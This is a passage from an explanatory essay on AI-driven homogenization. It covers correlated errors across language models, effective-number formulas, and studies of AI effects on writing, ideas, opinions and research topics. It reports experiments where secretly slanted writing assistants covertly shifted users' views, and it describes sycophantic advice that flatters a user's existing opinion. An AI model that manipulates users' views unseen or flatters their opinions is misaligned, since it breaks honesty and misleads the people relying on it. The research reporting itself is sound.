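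Members of the networks also keep the same neighbours throughout, and in the 2026 study they copy them equally often however much they use the AI. So the harm that Fazelpour and colleagues found comes from less exploring and more uniform advice, and any harm from people no longer talking to each other would be additional. Only the 2025 literature guide takes time away from colleagues, though the links to them remain.

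The uniform adviser also has current information on everyone's strategy and results (one round old for the 2025 literature guide). An adviser that learned only from published work would miss recent successes and might keep recommending methods that had stopped working. Almirall and Tucci's simulation illustrates the second problem. They replaced all the payoffs halfway through a run, making what the firms had learned obsolete, but fewer than one in twelve of the catalogue's practices lost support. This was because the firms were still using them, and the catalogue recorded how common a practice was among the leading firms without testing whether it still worked.

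Finally, the simulated researchers have no opinions that could be wrong. They see the value of their strategies directly, so an adviser can't flatter them or confirm a mistaken belief. Nearly every community in the 2026 study ended up sharing a single strategy, so lasting camps rarely formed. Personalization in these simulations means fitting advice to a user's situation, so the favourable results don't extend to advice fitted to the user's opinions.

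## Shared models and correlated errors

Unlike the simulated researchers, real people often can't tell whether advice is good, so they check whether others agree. Agreement is weak evidence if the others asked the same AI, or a different AI that makes the same mistakes. Errors are correlated when several sources tend to make them together, and a thousand agreeing opinions can then be little better evidence than a handful.

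### How much a thousand opinions are worth

Suppose a thousand people each estimate a treatment's success rate. Each person's error has two parts. Everyone shares one part, perhaps because they all asked the same AI, and the other part is the person's own. Let r be the fraction of the variance (the average squared error) that comes from the shared part. It is also the correlation between any two people's errors. Averaging n estimates shrinks the personal part but leaves the shared part as it was:

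variance of the average = variance of one estimate × (r + (1 − r)/n)

The average of m fully independent estimates would have a variance of 1/m times that of one estimate. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of independent judgments:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Correlation (r) | 10 people | 1,000 people | Any number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | No limit |
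| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91 | At most 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | At most 10 |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 | At most 2.5 |

If the errors in people's estimates have a pairwise correlation of 0.1, averaging a thousand estimates is about as accurate as averaging ten independent ones. Adding a million more people would barely help, because a correlation of r limits the group to the equivalent of 1/r independent estimates.

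The formula assumes that everyone's errors are equally large, that every pair has the same correlation, and that the group takes a plain average. It also assumes that errors cancel out over many questions. If everyone always overestimates by five points, the average does too, whatever r is. For yes-or-no votes, the effective number is only a rough guide to how often the majority is right.

People who never use AI also make correlated errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical correlation between human forecasters' errors, which would make a thousand forecasters only as informative as three to ten independent ones.

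A shared adviser can still be a good one when the effective number of opinions is low. If people's estimates are typically off by 10 points and the correlation between their errors, r, is 0.1, the error of their average never falls much below 3.2 points, however many people take part. An adviser that is typically off by 2 points is more accurate than the average of any number of these people, even though a thousand people repeating its answer count as only one opinion. Independent judges can match a more accurate adviser by majority vote, but it may take many of them. Matching an adviser that is right 90% of the time takes about 40 judges who are each right 60% of the time, or about 4,100 who are each right 51% of the time.

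### A better tool for each user and a worse result for all

A shared algorithm can make a group's decisions worse overall even when it is more accurate than anyone's own judgment. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved this for two firms hiring from the same pool of applicants in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, whose title refers to many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. In their model, each firm ranks the applicants using either its own evaluator or a tool that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire one person each, in random order, choosing the highest applicant on their list who is still available.

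Suppose there are three applicants, worth 200, 100 and 0 to whichever firm hires them. A firm's own ranking puts the best applicant first 57% of the time, and the tool does so 60% of the time. (In one of the ranking models that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, every additional pair in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor. Here the factor is 0.5 for a firm's own ranking and 0.46 for the tool.) The average value of each firm's hire is then:

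| | A firm that uses the tool | A firm that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Neither firm uses the tool | – | 124.1 |
| One firm uses it | 127.7 | 122.9 |
| Both firms use it | 123.6 | – |

A firm is better off with the tool whatever the other firm does. So both adopt it, and both end up slightly worse off than if neither had. The firm that hires first gains 4.3 on average from the better ranking, but the firm that hires second loses 5.4 because it has to take the next name on the same list. If the list wrongly puts the best applicant last, neither firm hires her, whereas the second firm might have hired her if it had used a separate ranking. The firms' combined total is highest when only one of them uses the tool. Similarly, O'Brien and colleagues' simulated communities did best when only half the researchers had an AI.

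The loss in this example is half a percent, and it occurs only if the tool puts the best applicant first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. Above that range, both firms gain from sharing the tool. Kleinberg and Raghavan give one case with a loss of about 4% and another, with three firms, in which each gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. With some kinds of ranking error, sharing makes no difference or helps. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets an upper limit on the loss in a hiring market with advice and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in that market.

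Inquiry also differs from hiring because every doctor can use the better treatment, while only one firm can hire the best applicant. A closer parallel to hiring is teams choosing which compounds to test. A team usually learns less from repeating another team's test than from testing a different promising compound. If all the teams work down the same list, they are likely to miss a good compound that the list ranks low.

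### How often models make the same mistakes

People who use different AI products might escape these problems if the products make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether models err differently, using more than 350 models' answers to two large sets of multiple-choice questions. They took the questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

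| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer, average pair | 60% | 42% |
| Same wrong answer if models guessed at random | 33% | 13% |

One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company has announced any connection between the two. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for whether models came from the same developer.

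Models can easily make the same mistakes more often than random guessing would predict, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. People also fall for the same trick questions. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) compares models with people. Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already answered each of the 1,000 questions, and Kohli counted their most common answer as correct.

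The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so by the formula above, the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. A second method, which does not assume that every pair is equally correlated, gave almost the same number. The nine models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. A majority vote of independent models with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. Differences in question difficulty, measured by how much the people disagreed, explained only a small part of this gap. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if they had been independent. Asking them to reason step by step before answering made their errors slightly more alike.

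Kohli simulated panels of ten people by drawing from the hundred answers. Across this and two similar sets of questions, these panels were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges, and the models to between 2.2 and 2.5. The comparison favours people because a majority of people decided what was correct, so if the models share an unusual but defensible reading of a sentence, it counts as a shared error.

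Tests with more objective answers show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, from three competing companies, on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which makes the three models together about as informative as 1.2 independent forecasters. Three people with typical human correlations would be as informative as 1.9 to 2.5. However, the human figure comes from other research, and errors can also be correlated through bad luck, because when something unlikely happens, everyone who sensibly gave it a low probability looks wrong.

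In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but someone who did not already know the law could not have told which one.

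Users may be no worse off when models' errors become more similar, because the errors may also become rarer. If two models are each wrong a fraction p of the time, and their errors have correlation r, both are wrong on p² + r × p(1 − p) of questions. With p at 30% and r at 0.3, that is about 15%. If newer models are each wrong only 10% of the time but r doubles to 0.6, it is about 6%. A group that trusts the newer models makes fewer shared mistakes, though its members are less likely to discover the remaining ones by comparing answers.

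### Similar answers to open questions

Many questions people bring to an AI, such as which explanations to consider or what to try next, have no single right answer. In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave three standard creativity tests to 22 models and 102 people. The study appeared in *PNAS Nexus* in March 2026 as *Large language models are homogeneously creative*. Their main comparison used only seven models, each from a different developer, so that related models would not inflate the similarity.

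They measured variety with a program that turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar lists. The scores below are average distances between the answers of two models or two people. Zero means no difference in meaning, and higher scores mean more variety.

| Test | Seven models | People |
|---|---|---|
| List creative uses for an everyday object | 0.46 | 0.74 |
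| Write a chain of words, each prompted by the last | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| List ten unrelated words | 0.67 | 0.82 |

Individually, the models' answers were about as original as people's, so a user would have no reason to suspect a problem. The models still scored lower on variety, 0.71 against 0.85 for people, when Wenger and Kenett compared only one-word uses for the objects, so the difference was not just a matter of style. Telling the models to be as novel and bold as possible raised their score on the first test from 0.46 to 0.58, still well short of the human score.

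In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 open-ended requests that people had typed into a chatbot and put each one to 25 models, 50 times per model. On a scale where answers with the same meaning score 1, the average similarity between two models' answers to the same request ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Answers to unrelated requests usually scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

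Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that this comparison makes the models look more alike than they are, because any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format. They found that even answers expressing different ideas in response to the same request had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. A smaller effect remained, since pairs in the original study exceeded a similarity of 0.8 two to three times as often as these different-idea pairs.

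Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models from three companies for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Of the 750 answers, 80.5% compared time to a river. However, time was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Neither they nor Jiang and colleagues had human answers for comparison. Wenger and Kenett did, so their study is the best evidence of the three that models' answers vary less than people's, although it covers only short word tasks.

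In all three studies, every model received the same request in the same words. Real users describe their own circumstances, which should produce more varied answers. Similar answers also harm inquiry only if the ideas they leave out include good ones. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) come closer to testing that in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*. They found that on questions with many valid answers, leading models often repeated a few standard ones.

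### Chatbots compared with web search

For many people, the alternative to asking an AI is a web search. Wright, Masud and colleagues compared the two in *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), which the University of Copenhagen publicized in September 2026 in *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026). The researchers put 155 topics, including nuclear weapons, marriage, the Falklands War and K-pop, into 200 request templates, such as "write me an essay about", and gave the requests to 27 models. Programs then split the 1.7 million answers into 70 million claims and grouped those that meant the same thing.

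The measure of breadth works like an effective number of different claims. If 100 claims are equally common, the score is 100. If one claim makes up half of a model's output and 50 others share the rest equally, the score is about 14. Wright and colleagues also applied the measure to the top 40 Google results for each topic for comparison.

Every model scored below the search results. The best, GPT-5, averaged 2,621, compared with 3,110 for search. Search was therefore 18.7% broader than GPT-5, which makes GPT-5 about 15.7% narrower. The press release uses the 18.7% figure for the reverse comparison, describing GPT-5's information as "at least 18.7 per cent less varied".

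The press release also mentions Gemini and Claude as examples of chatbots, but the study tested neither. Its models were three from OpenAI (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5) and 24 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, released between 2022 and 2025. Within that range, three things affected breadth:

- Newer models generally did better, except in the Qwen family. Gemma 3 and GPT-5 made the largest gains over their predecessors.
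- Models that received passages from web pages along with the request did much better. On average, this raised the score by about 70%.
- Larger models did worse than smaller ones. Wright and colleagues suspect that they memorize more and so repeat the same material.

The finding about search-connected models matters most for current products, since many chatbots now search the web before answering. The benefit depends on what the search returns. Topics from the United States benefited more than those from several other countries, probably because the researchers searched from the US. For five of the eight countries where they could make the comparison, the models' claims matched the English Wikipedia significantly better than the Wikipedia in the local language.

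The study does not show that someone who switches from Google to a chatbot learns less. Few people read 40 web pages on a topic, and someone who reads only the first result may see fewer claims than a chatbot would give them. The comparison is more informative about a whole population, because people click on different pages but may all get much the same answer from a chatbot. The score also measures breadth rather than accuracy, so a false claim on a web page raises it as much as a true one.

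### What a second brand adds

Someone who doubts an AI's answer can ask a competitor's model. If each model is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions, the value of the second opinion depends on how correlated their errors are.

| Correlation of errors | How often the models disagree | Chance that an answer they agree on is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 1.2% |
| 0.2 | 14% | 3.3% |
| 0.4 | 11% | 5.2% |
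| 0.8 | 4% | 8.5% |

If a single model has a 10% chance of being wrong, agreement from a second model halves that risk when the correlation between their errors is 0.4, which is close to what Kohli measured. Agreement from a fully independent model would cut it to about an eighth. At a correlation of 0.8, agreement lowers the risk only slightly. Disagreement is useful at any of these levels because it shows that at least one model is wrong.

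Whether two models come from the same company is a poor guide to where the pair falls in this table. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was 0.44 for models from the same company and 0.39 for models from different companies, and the three most similar pairs each combined models from different companies. When Kohli kept only the best model from each of the seven companies, the equivalent number of independent judges fell to 1.9. In Kim and colleagues' study, coming from the same company raised a pair's rate of identical wrong answers by about two percentage points on the first set of questions. The models' accuracy mattered more, so people who choose the best product from each of several companies may be choosing those whose remaining mistakes are most alike. Wenger and Kenett found a similar pattern in creative answers, with five models from the Llama family hardly more alike than models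 from different developers.

Competing companies may build similar models because they train them in similar ways on much of the same text. Jiang and colleagues suggest that some models may also have learned from text that other models wrote. Outsiders can't easily check, because companies keep most training details secret.

Even when different brands make less similar errors, users may hardly notice. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, paired up 15 open models and read each one's verdict on true and false claims from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But both models in these mixed pairs accepted the same false claim 8.9% of the time, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With a second way of reading the verdicts, the rate was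 slightly higher for mixed pairs than for same-family pairs. How often two models are wrong together also depends on how often each is wrong, so replacing a model with a less accurate one from another company can cancel the benefit of less similar errors.

Asking one model to play several roles is an even weaker substitute. Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026), in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, gave 25 copies of a small model different personas and starting opinions on a contested topic, and had each copy write about it ten times. Copies that saw only their own earlier replies lost 44% of the variance in their opinions on average. Copies that also read each other's replies ended up with even less variance in 98 of 108 comparisons.

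## How AI use changes the variety of what people write, think and study

AI models often give similar answers, but users may ignore, edit or add to those answers, so researchers have to compare what people themselves produce to find out whether people are becoming more alike. *Bland new world*, a September 2026 feature in Nature, describes researchers' worry that AI is homogenizing culture and thought. The evidence for this covers writing style, ideas, opinions and the topics scientists study. A group whose members all write in the same style can still test every option, but a group whose members share the same ideas or opinions, or study the same topics, may never test some options.

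### Writing style

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026) analysed more than 880,000 texts. In one test, GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrote 2,000 texts that people had written before ChatGPT's release, half of them Reddit stories and half abstracts of computer science papers. The instructions were neutral, such as to rephrase the text or correct its grammar. Rewriting reduced the variance of writing complexity by 21–50%, depending on the model and the texts. Variance is an average of squared distances, so a typical text's distance from the average fell by less, about 11–29%. The variance rose in one case, when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts, but that could be due to chance.

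The models largely kept the content. On a scale where identical meanings score 1, 87% of comparisons between an original and its rewrite scored above 0.95. Scores like these probably can't rule out small changes that matter in research, such as dropping the word "probably".

Sourati and colleagues also looked at how the variance of writing complexity changed month by month from 2018, in three kinds of published text.

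| | Texts | When ChatGPT launched | Afterwards | Did AI use predict the change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit stories | 318,490 | No clear change | Variance fell | Yes |
| Local news articles | 379,583 | Sharp drop | Variance fell slightly | No |
| Computer science abstracts | 80,238 | No clear change | Variance fell faster than before | Yes |

AI is a plausible cause of these trends, but the evidence is weaker than in the rewriting test. The abstracts were already becoming more uniform before ChatGPT, although their variety fell almost three times as fast afterward. Variety in local news dropped immediately after ChatGPT's release, before many reporters could have adopted it. The Reddit prediction relies on a statistical model that estimates about 40 numbers from about 60 months of data. The 21–50% figure comes from having a model rewrite everything, so it doesn't measure how much more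 uniform people's published writing has become.

A more uniform style mainly affects inquiry when researchers use texts to learn about the people who wrote them. Programs that infer traits such as age, personality and political affiliation from a text were about six percentage points less accurate after AI had rewritten it. The rewriting also introduced a bias, because the programs more often mistook Republicans for Democrats.

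### Ideas

In an early experiment on ideas, reported in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some wrote alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers could use AI.

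| Change compared with writing alone | One AI idea | Up to five AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness, such as how publishable the story seemed | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to other stories in the same group, on a scale of 0–100 | +0.87 points | +0.72 points |

The increases in similarity amount to 10.7% and 8.9% of the 8.1-point range of scores for stories written without AI, so they are larger than they look. Writers who could use AI also produced stories about 5% closer in meaning to the AI's ideas, which suggests that they built on those ideas. Access to five ideas improved the stories' ratings more than access to one, without making the stories any more alike.

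Doshi and Hauser compare writing with AI to a social dilemma. Each writer does better with AI, but together they produce a narrower range of stories. The two firms that shared a hiring tool faced a similar conflict.

The less creative writers gained the most from AI. Doshi and Hauser had measured each person's creativity beforehand by asking for ten unrelated words. Among the people who scored highest, access to AI made little difference to how readers rated their stories. AI therefore improved the weaker stories without noticeably worsening the best ones. It also made the stories somewhat less varied, which would matter to a group that wanted many different stories but would matter little to one that needed only a single excellent story.

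de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, pooled 61 measurements from 19 studies that compared people using AI with people working without it. They found a small but statistically significant fall in variety. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), gives its size as d = 0.334, which means that the average similarity was about a third of a standard deviation higher with AI. If the similarity scores follow a bell curve, a random score from people using AI would exceed a random score from people working without it about 59% of the time. With no effect, it would do so 50% of the time.

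*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), an earlier meta-analysis, found a much larger effect. It reviewed 28 studies with 8,214 participants on several questions about AI and creativity, and estimated that AI use reduced the diversity of ideas by 0.86 standard deviations. With a difference of that size, ideas produced without AI would be more diverse than ideas produced with it in about 73% of random comparisons. Reviews that choose different studies and measures can get different averages, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

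The size of the effect also depends on the task. Dolan (2026) reports in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* that de Rooij and Biskjaer found the strongest effect when people had to solve a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport. The effect was weaker when people listed creative uses for an everyday object, a task with few constraints. This is bad news for inquiry, because proposing explanations for a disease is more like solving a defined problem than listing uses for an object.

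Studies outside laboratories also found slightly less variety in essays and artworks made after AI tools became common than in earlier ones. In other studies, people who had used AI still produced more similar work on a later task without it. De Rooij and Biskjaer treat both results as tentative because they rest on few studies. If the second result holds up, letting people work alone after consulting an AI may not fully restore the variety of their work.

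### Opinions

An AI can also influence what people believe while they use it for something else. Mor Naaman's group at Cornell tested this in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), in which 1,506 Americans wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone. For the others, GPT-3 suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The researchers had secretly instructed it to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

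People with a slanted assistant were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue for the assistant's side in a given sentence. Some may have accepted suggestions just to finish sooner, since the effect on the posts was larger among those who wrote quickly. But the effect was still clear among people who spent four to six minutes on their posts. On average, this group wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any of the assistant's words.

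The assistants also changed people's answers in a survey after the task. Among people who had written alone, 35% said social media is good for society, compared with 45% of those whose assistant favoured it. Answers shifted by about a fifth of a standard deviation in both directions. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant, and 30% of those who disagreed, thought its suggestions were unbalanced.

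*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two later experiments by the group, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, with 2,582 people. In the first, people wrote about standardized testing in schools. Those with a slanted assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote alone. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect, so the assistant seems to have done more than supply information.

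The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% of people who accepted none of the assistant's suggestions. Jakesch and colleagues had found that people accept fewer suggestions when they disagree with an assistant, so this group probably started out further than average from the assistant's position, which makes their shift more striking.

In the second experiment, Williams-Ceci's team recorded people's views weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The views of people with an assistant again moved towards the assistant's side, while the views of people without one did not. Warning people about the bias beforehand or telling them about it straight afterwards made no difference. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that roughly three quarters of the people with an assistant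 still called it reasonable and balanced.

We don't know how long the shift lasts. In the 2023 experiment, people wrote for about six minutes on average and took the survey in the same session. The later experiments also measured only short-term effects. The shift could fade within a day or build up in someone who uses the same assistant every week.

These experiments show that an assistant can move a group's average opinion, but that doesn't necessarily make its members' opinions more alike. If everyone's answer moves half a point in the same direction, people still disagree as much as before, but the group's average is off by half a point, however large the group is. Opinions become more similar only if the people furthest from the assistant's position move the most. If people use assistants with opposite slants, their opinions may spread further apart.

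A small shift can still matter when many people are close to changing their behaviour. In Zollman's model, a doctor will try the new treatment if she thinks it has a 51% chance of being better, but not if she thinks the chance is 49%. But Naaman's group asked mostly about contested policies and values, and used assistants with a much stronger slant than a company would probably build in by accident. So we can't infer from these experiments how far an ordinary assistant would move a doctor's estimate of a cure rate, which she can also check against her patients' results.

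### Research topics

The largest study of research topics, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), covers 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences, published between 1980 and 2025. It used a language model to identify papers whose titles and abstracts showed that the research had used AI, and found 310,957, or 0.75% of the total.

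Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received almost five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it became research project leaders 1.37 years earlier. But the scientists who used AI may also have had, for example, better equipment or more ambitious colleagues. The advantage remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists in similar early-career positions, though they acknowledge that they can't fully establish that AI caused it.

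To measure the range of topics, the researchers represented each paper as a point in a space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then measured the distance from the centre of a batch of papers to the farthest paper in it. This distance was 4.63% shorter for AI papers than for other papers. AI papers were also less evenly spread across topics. The narrowing appeared in all six sciences and in more than 70% of the 200-plus smaller fields.

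Hao and colleagues found that AI papers cover a narrower range of topics than other papers, which doesn't quite show that AI "shrinks" the range science studies, as they write. Extra AI papers on popular topics don't remove other work on unpopular ones. The overall range shrinks only if scientists who would have studied something else move to the popular topics, which could happen because AI papers bring more citations. Comparing batches also doesn't account for scientists who use AI publishing more papers. Some of the 4.63% difference may reflect shared vocabulary, because a paper's position depends on its title and abstract, and AI papers often describe similar methods.

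Hao and colleagues found that the availability of data best explained the concentration. AI papers cluster in areas that already have plenty of data, and neither a topic's popularity nor its funding accounted for the pattern. The papers that cite a given AI paper cover slightly more ground than those that cite a given non-AI paper, so follow-up work doesn't explain the narrowing either. AI research seems to narrow because so much of it starts in the same data-rich areas.

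The study also found that papers that cite the same AI paper are 22% less likely to cite each other than papers that cite the same non-AI paper. The resulting citation network looks like a star with a popular paper at the centre. Research teams that used AI were also smaller, with an average of 5.6 members instead of 6.9, mostly because they had fewer junior scientists.

Zollman's results suggest that having fewer links might help these scientists keep different options open, but only if they are trying different things. Scientists who start from the same paper and the same data may not be. Across all the papers that Hao and colleagues compared, the most similar pairs did not cite each other, which suggests that some teams had done nearly the same work without knowing it. The University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* uses the study's phrase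 "lonely crowds" for popular topics where many scientists work with little contact.

Hao and colleagues point out that overlapping work can help scientists replicate findings and turn them into practical solutions. If ten teams test the same treatment, they are more likely than one team to find out that an early success was luck. But they have to compare results, which is less likely when their papers don't cite each other.

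Most of this research predates AI advisers. The most common methods in these papers include support vector machines and convolutional neural networks, which analyze data but can't hold a conversation. Hao and colleagues found similar patterns in recent work that used language models, but they call that analysis preliminary. An adviser that can discuss any question may draw scientists to data-rich topics less strongly than a tool that needs a large dataset.

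### An illusion of having looked everywhere

Scientists may not notice that they are studying a narrower range of questions. The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett, whose classification of AI's roles O'Brien and colleagues used in their simulations, argued this in *Nature* in 2024. AI tools make some questions much easier to study, particularly those that scientists can answer by finding patterns in large datasets. Scientists who rely on the tools turn towards those questions and get many results quickly. They may then believe they have explored every promising hypothesis, when they have explored only the ones that suit the tools. Messeri and Crockett call this an illusion of exploratory breadth.

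The history of ulcer research shows how AI could make a narrow search seem complete. Radomski and colleagues found that papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953 hardly ever mentioned bacteria. If a researcher in 1953 could have asked an AI trained on those papers for a hundred hypotheses, it might have offered a hundred variations on acid, diet and stress. After going through them all, the researcher would have had good reason to feel thorough, and less reason than before to look for a cause missing from the list, such as bacteria.

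Messeri and Crockett also describe an illusion of explanatory depth, in which scientists overestimate how well they understand something because an AI predicts it well. In a third illusion, of objectivity, scientists treat the AI as having no point of view, although its training data and its designers' choices give it one. This illusion could make the narrowing harder to correct, because a scientist who thinks the AI is neutral sees little need for a colleague with a different approach.

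Hao and colleagues found that research using AI clusters where data are plentiful, which supports the claim that AI narrows what scientists study. But they looked only at what scientists published, so their study doesn't test whether scientists believe they have covered more ground than they have. The writing experiments show that people can be unaware of an AI's influence, since most participants with a slanted assistant thought it was balanced. However, those participants spent only a few minutes on a topic outside their work, and a scientist who knows her field may be better at seeing what an AI has left out.

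Like AI, microscopes and statistical software made some questions easier to study than others, and science as a whole studied more as a result. But an AI adviser can also help scientists choose the question, the method and the interpretation. Whether its effect on science differs from that of earlier tools depends on how many scientists rely on it for the same decisions.

### How much should a group worry?

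Most of the measured effects are small, and many come from short tasks in which nobody was trying to find out what is true. De Rooij and Biskjaer stress that their results don't show that AI makes people less creative. Readers liked the more similar stories better. Work can also become more alike because people have dropped bad ideas. In Fazelpour and colleagues' simulations, variety fell most in the conditions where AI also improved the final strategies.

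People may also react by trying to be different. If most grant applications start to sound the same, an unusual one could stand out. Some people already limit how they use AI, and Naaman told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before asking it for help. About a quarter of the people with a slanted assistant in the 2023 experiment accepted none of its suggestions, but the later experiments suggest that rejecting suggestions may not protect them. In science, the rewards currently seem to favour conformity, since AI papers receive about twice as many citations a year as other papers.

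These studies measured how alike people's work was on average, not whether groups using AI reached better answers than groups without it. We can learn little about rare ideas from that average. Suppose the correct explanation for a disease occurs to only one person in a hundred. The table shows the chance that at least one member of a group thinks of it, and how that chance changes if AI use makes the idea rarer.

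| Share of people who think of the idea | Team of 10 | Group of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 99.3% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 9.5% |

If AI use halves the share of people who have the idea, the small team's chance of having it also halves, while the large group will almost certainly still have it. If the idea all but disappears, the large group will probably miss it too. Both changes would have almost the same effect on average similarity because so few people had the idea before, so the small average effect in the meta-analysis is compatible with either outcome. Even in the large group, the idea helps only if the few people who have it test it and tell the others.

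## Personalized advice: useful variety or separate camps

If giving everyone the same answer can cause a large group to lose a good idea, giving people different advice might preserve it. Two doctors who describe different patients to an AI adviser may come away with different treatments to try, and the group can learn from both. But each doctor may also come away a little surer of the opinion they already held. Both are cases of personalization, which can mean fitting advice to a user's situation, opinions or tastes.

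### Situation, opinions and tastes

Suppose an adviser has three notes about a doctor: most of her patients are elderly, she doubts the new treatment, and she usually prescribes once-daily pills.

If the adviser uses the note about her patients, it tailors its answer to her situation. A colleague with younger patients may get a different recommendation, and then the two of them will test both treatments. This kind of advice helped the communities that Fazelpour and colleagues simulated.

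If the adviser uses the note about her doubts to fit its answer to her opinion, it might list the new treatment's weaknesses and leave out its strengths. That would be sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user even when this makes its answers less accurate.

The note about pills is about her preferences. An adviser that relies on it will suggest another daily pill, and she may never hear about a weekly injection that works better.

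Avi Staiman and Hong Zhou explain in The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, that many assistants leave the underlying model unchanged and add saved information about the user to each request. This information often mixes preferences about tone, length and format with the user's beliefs and earlier conclusions. Staiman and Zhou want products to keep the two separate.

### Playing safe with a user's tastes

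*The Basic B\*\*\*\* Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025) compared people's choices with those AI agents made for them. In one experiment, 348 people each picked 10 to 15 items from catalogues of 150 films, 150 books and 150 podcasts. Two agents then picked the same number for each person. The generic agent was given no information about the person, while the personalized agent was given a 20-line summary of the person's past ChatGPT conversations. The table shows the differences from people's own choices, in standard deviations.

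| | Generic agent | Personalized agent |
|---|---|---|
| How unusual the choices were | 2.20 lower | 0.74 higher |
| How evenly they covered the categories | 0.29 higher | No clear difference |
| How much the chosen items differed from each other | 0.29 higher | 0.18 lower |

The generic agent gave everyone popular items, which made people more alike. The personalized agent kept people different from each other but narrowed each person's range. It narrowed that range more when it chose one item at a time or had the person's earlier choices from the same catalogue. Matz told CBS News in June 2026 that AI tends to "play it safe within a user's preferences".

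The personalized agent does not always make choices more unusual. In a second study, agents chose between pages that 1,000 Facebook users already followed, and both the personalized and generic agents favored popular pages. The personalized agent favored them less, but it concentrated each user's choices on fewer topics than the generic agent.

A group can cope with narrow members if they cover different ground and talk to each other, but their narrowness makes it harder to combine ideas across fields. In Derex and Boyd's remedy task, the best ingredients came from joining two paths. Someone whose reading list covers only her own field is less likely to notice that a neighbouring field has the other half of a solution.

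However, these agents made the choices themselves. When AI only decided the order in which people saw the catalogue, people's choices hardly changed. So an adviser that only makes suggestions may narrow people's range of choices much less than an agent that acts for them.

### How people who want the truth end up in camps

Fitting advice to people's opinions carries a different risk, fragmentation. In *Scientific Polarization*, O'Connor and Weatherall (2017) showed how lasting camps can form among people who all want the truth, share all their results and never lie. They used Zollman's model of doctors choosing between two treatments, with every doctor linked to every other. Their one change was to make doctors trust a colleague's results less if the colleague's belief is far from their own.

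Let d be the distance between two doctors' beliefs, and let m set how quickly trust falls with distance. O'Connor and Weatherall state their rule in terms of how likely a doctor thinks it is that the reported evidence is real. In the version where doctors at worst ignore each other, it simplifies to:

weight = 1 − m × d (or zero, if that is negative)

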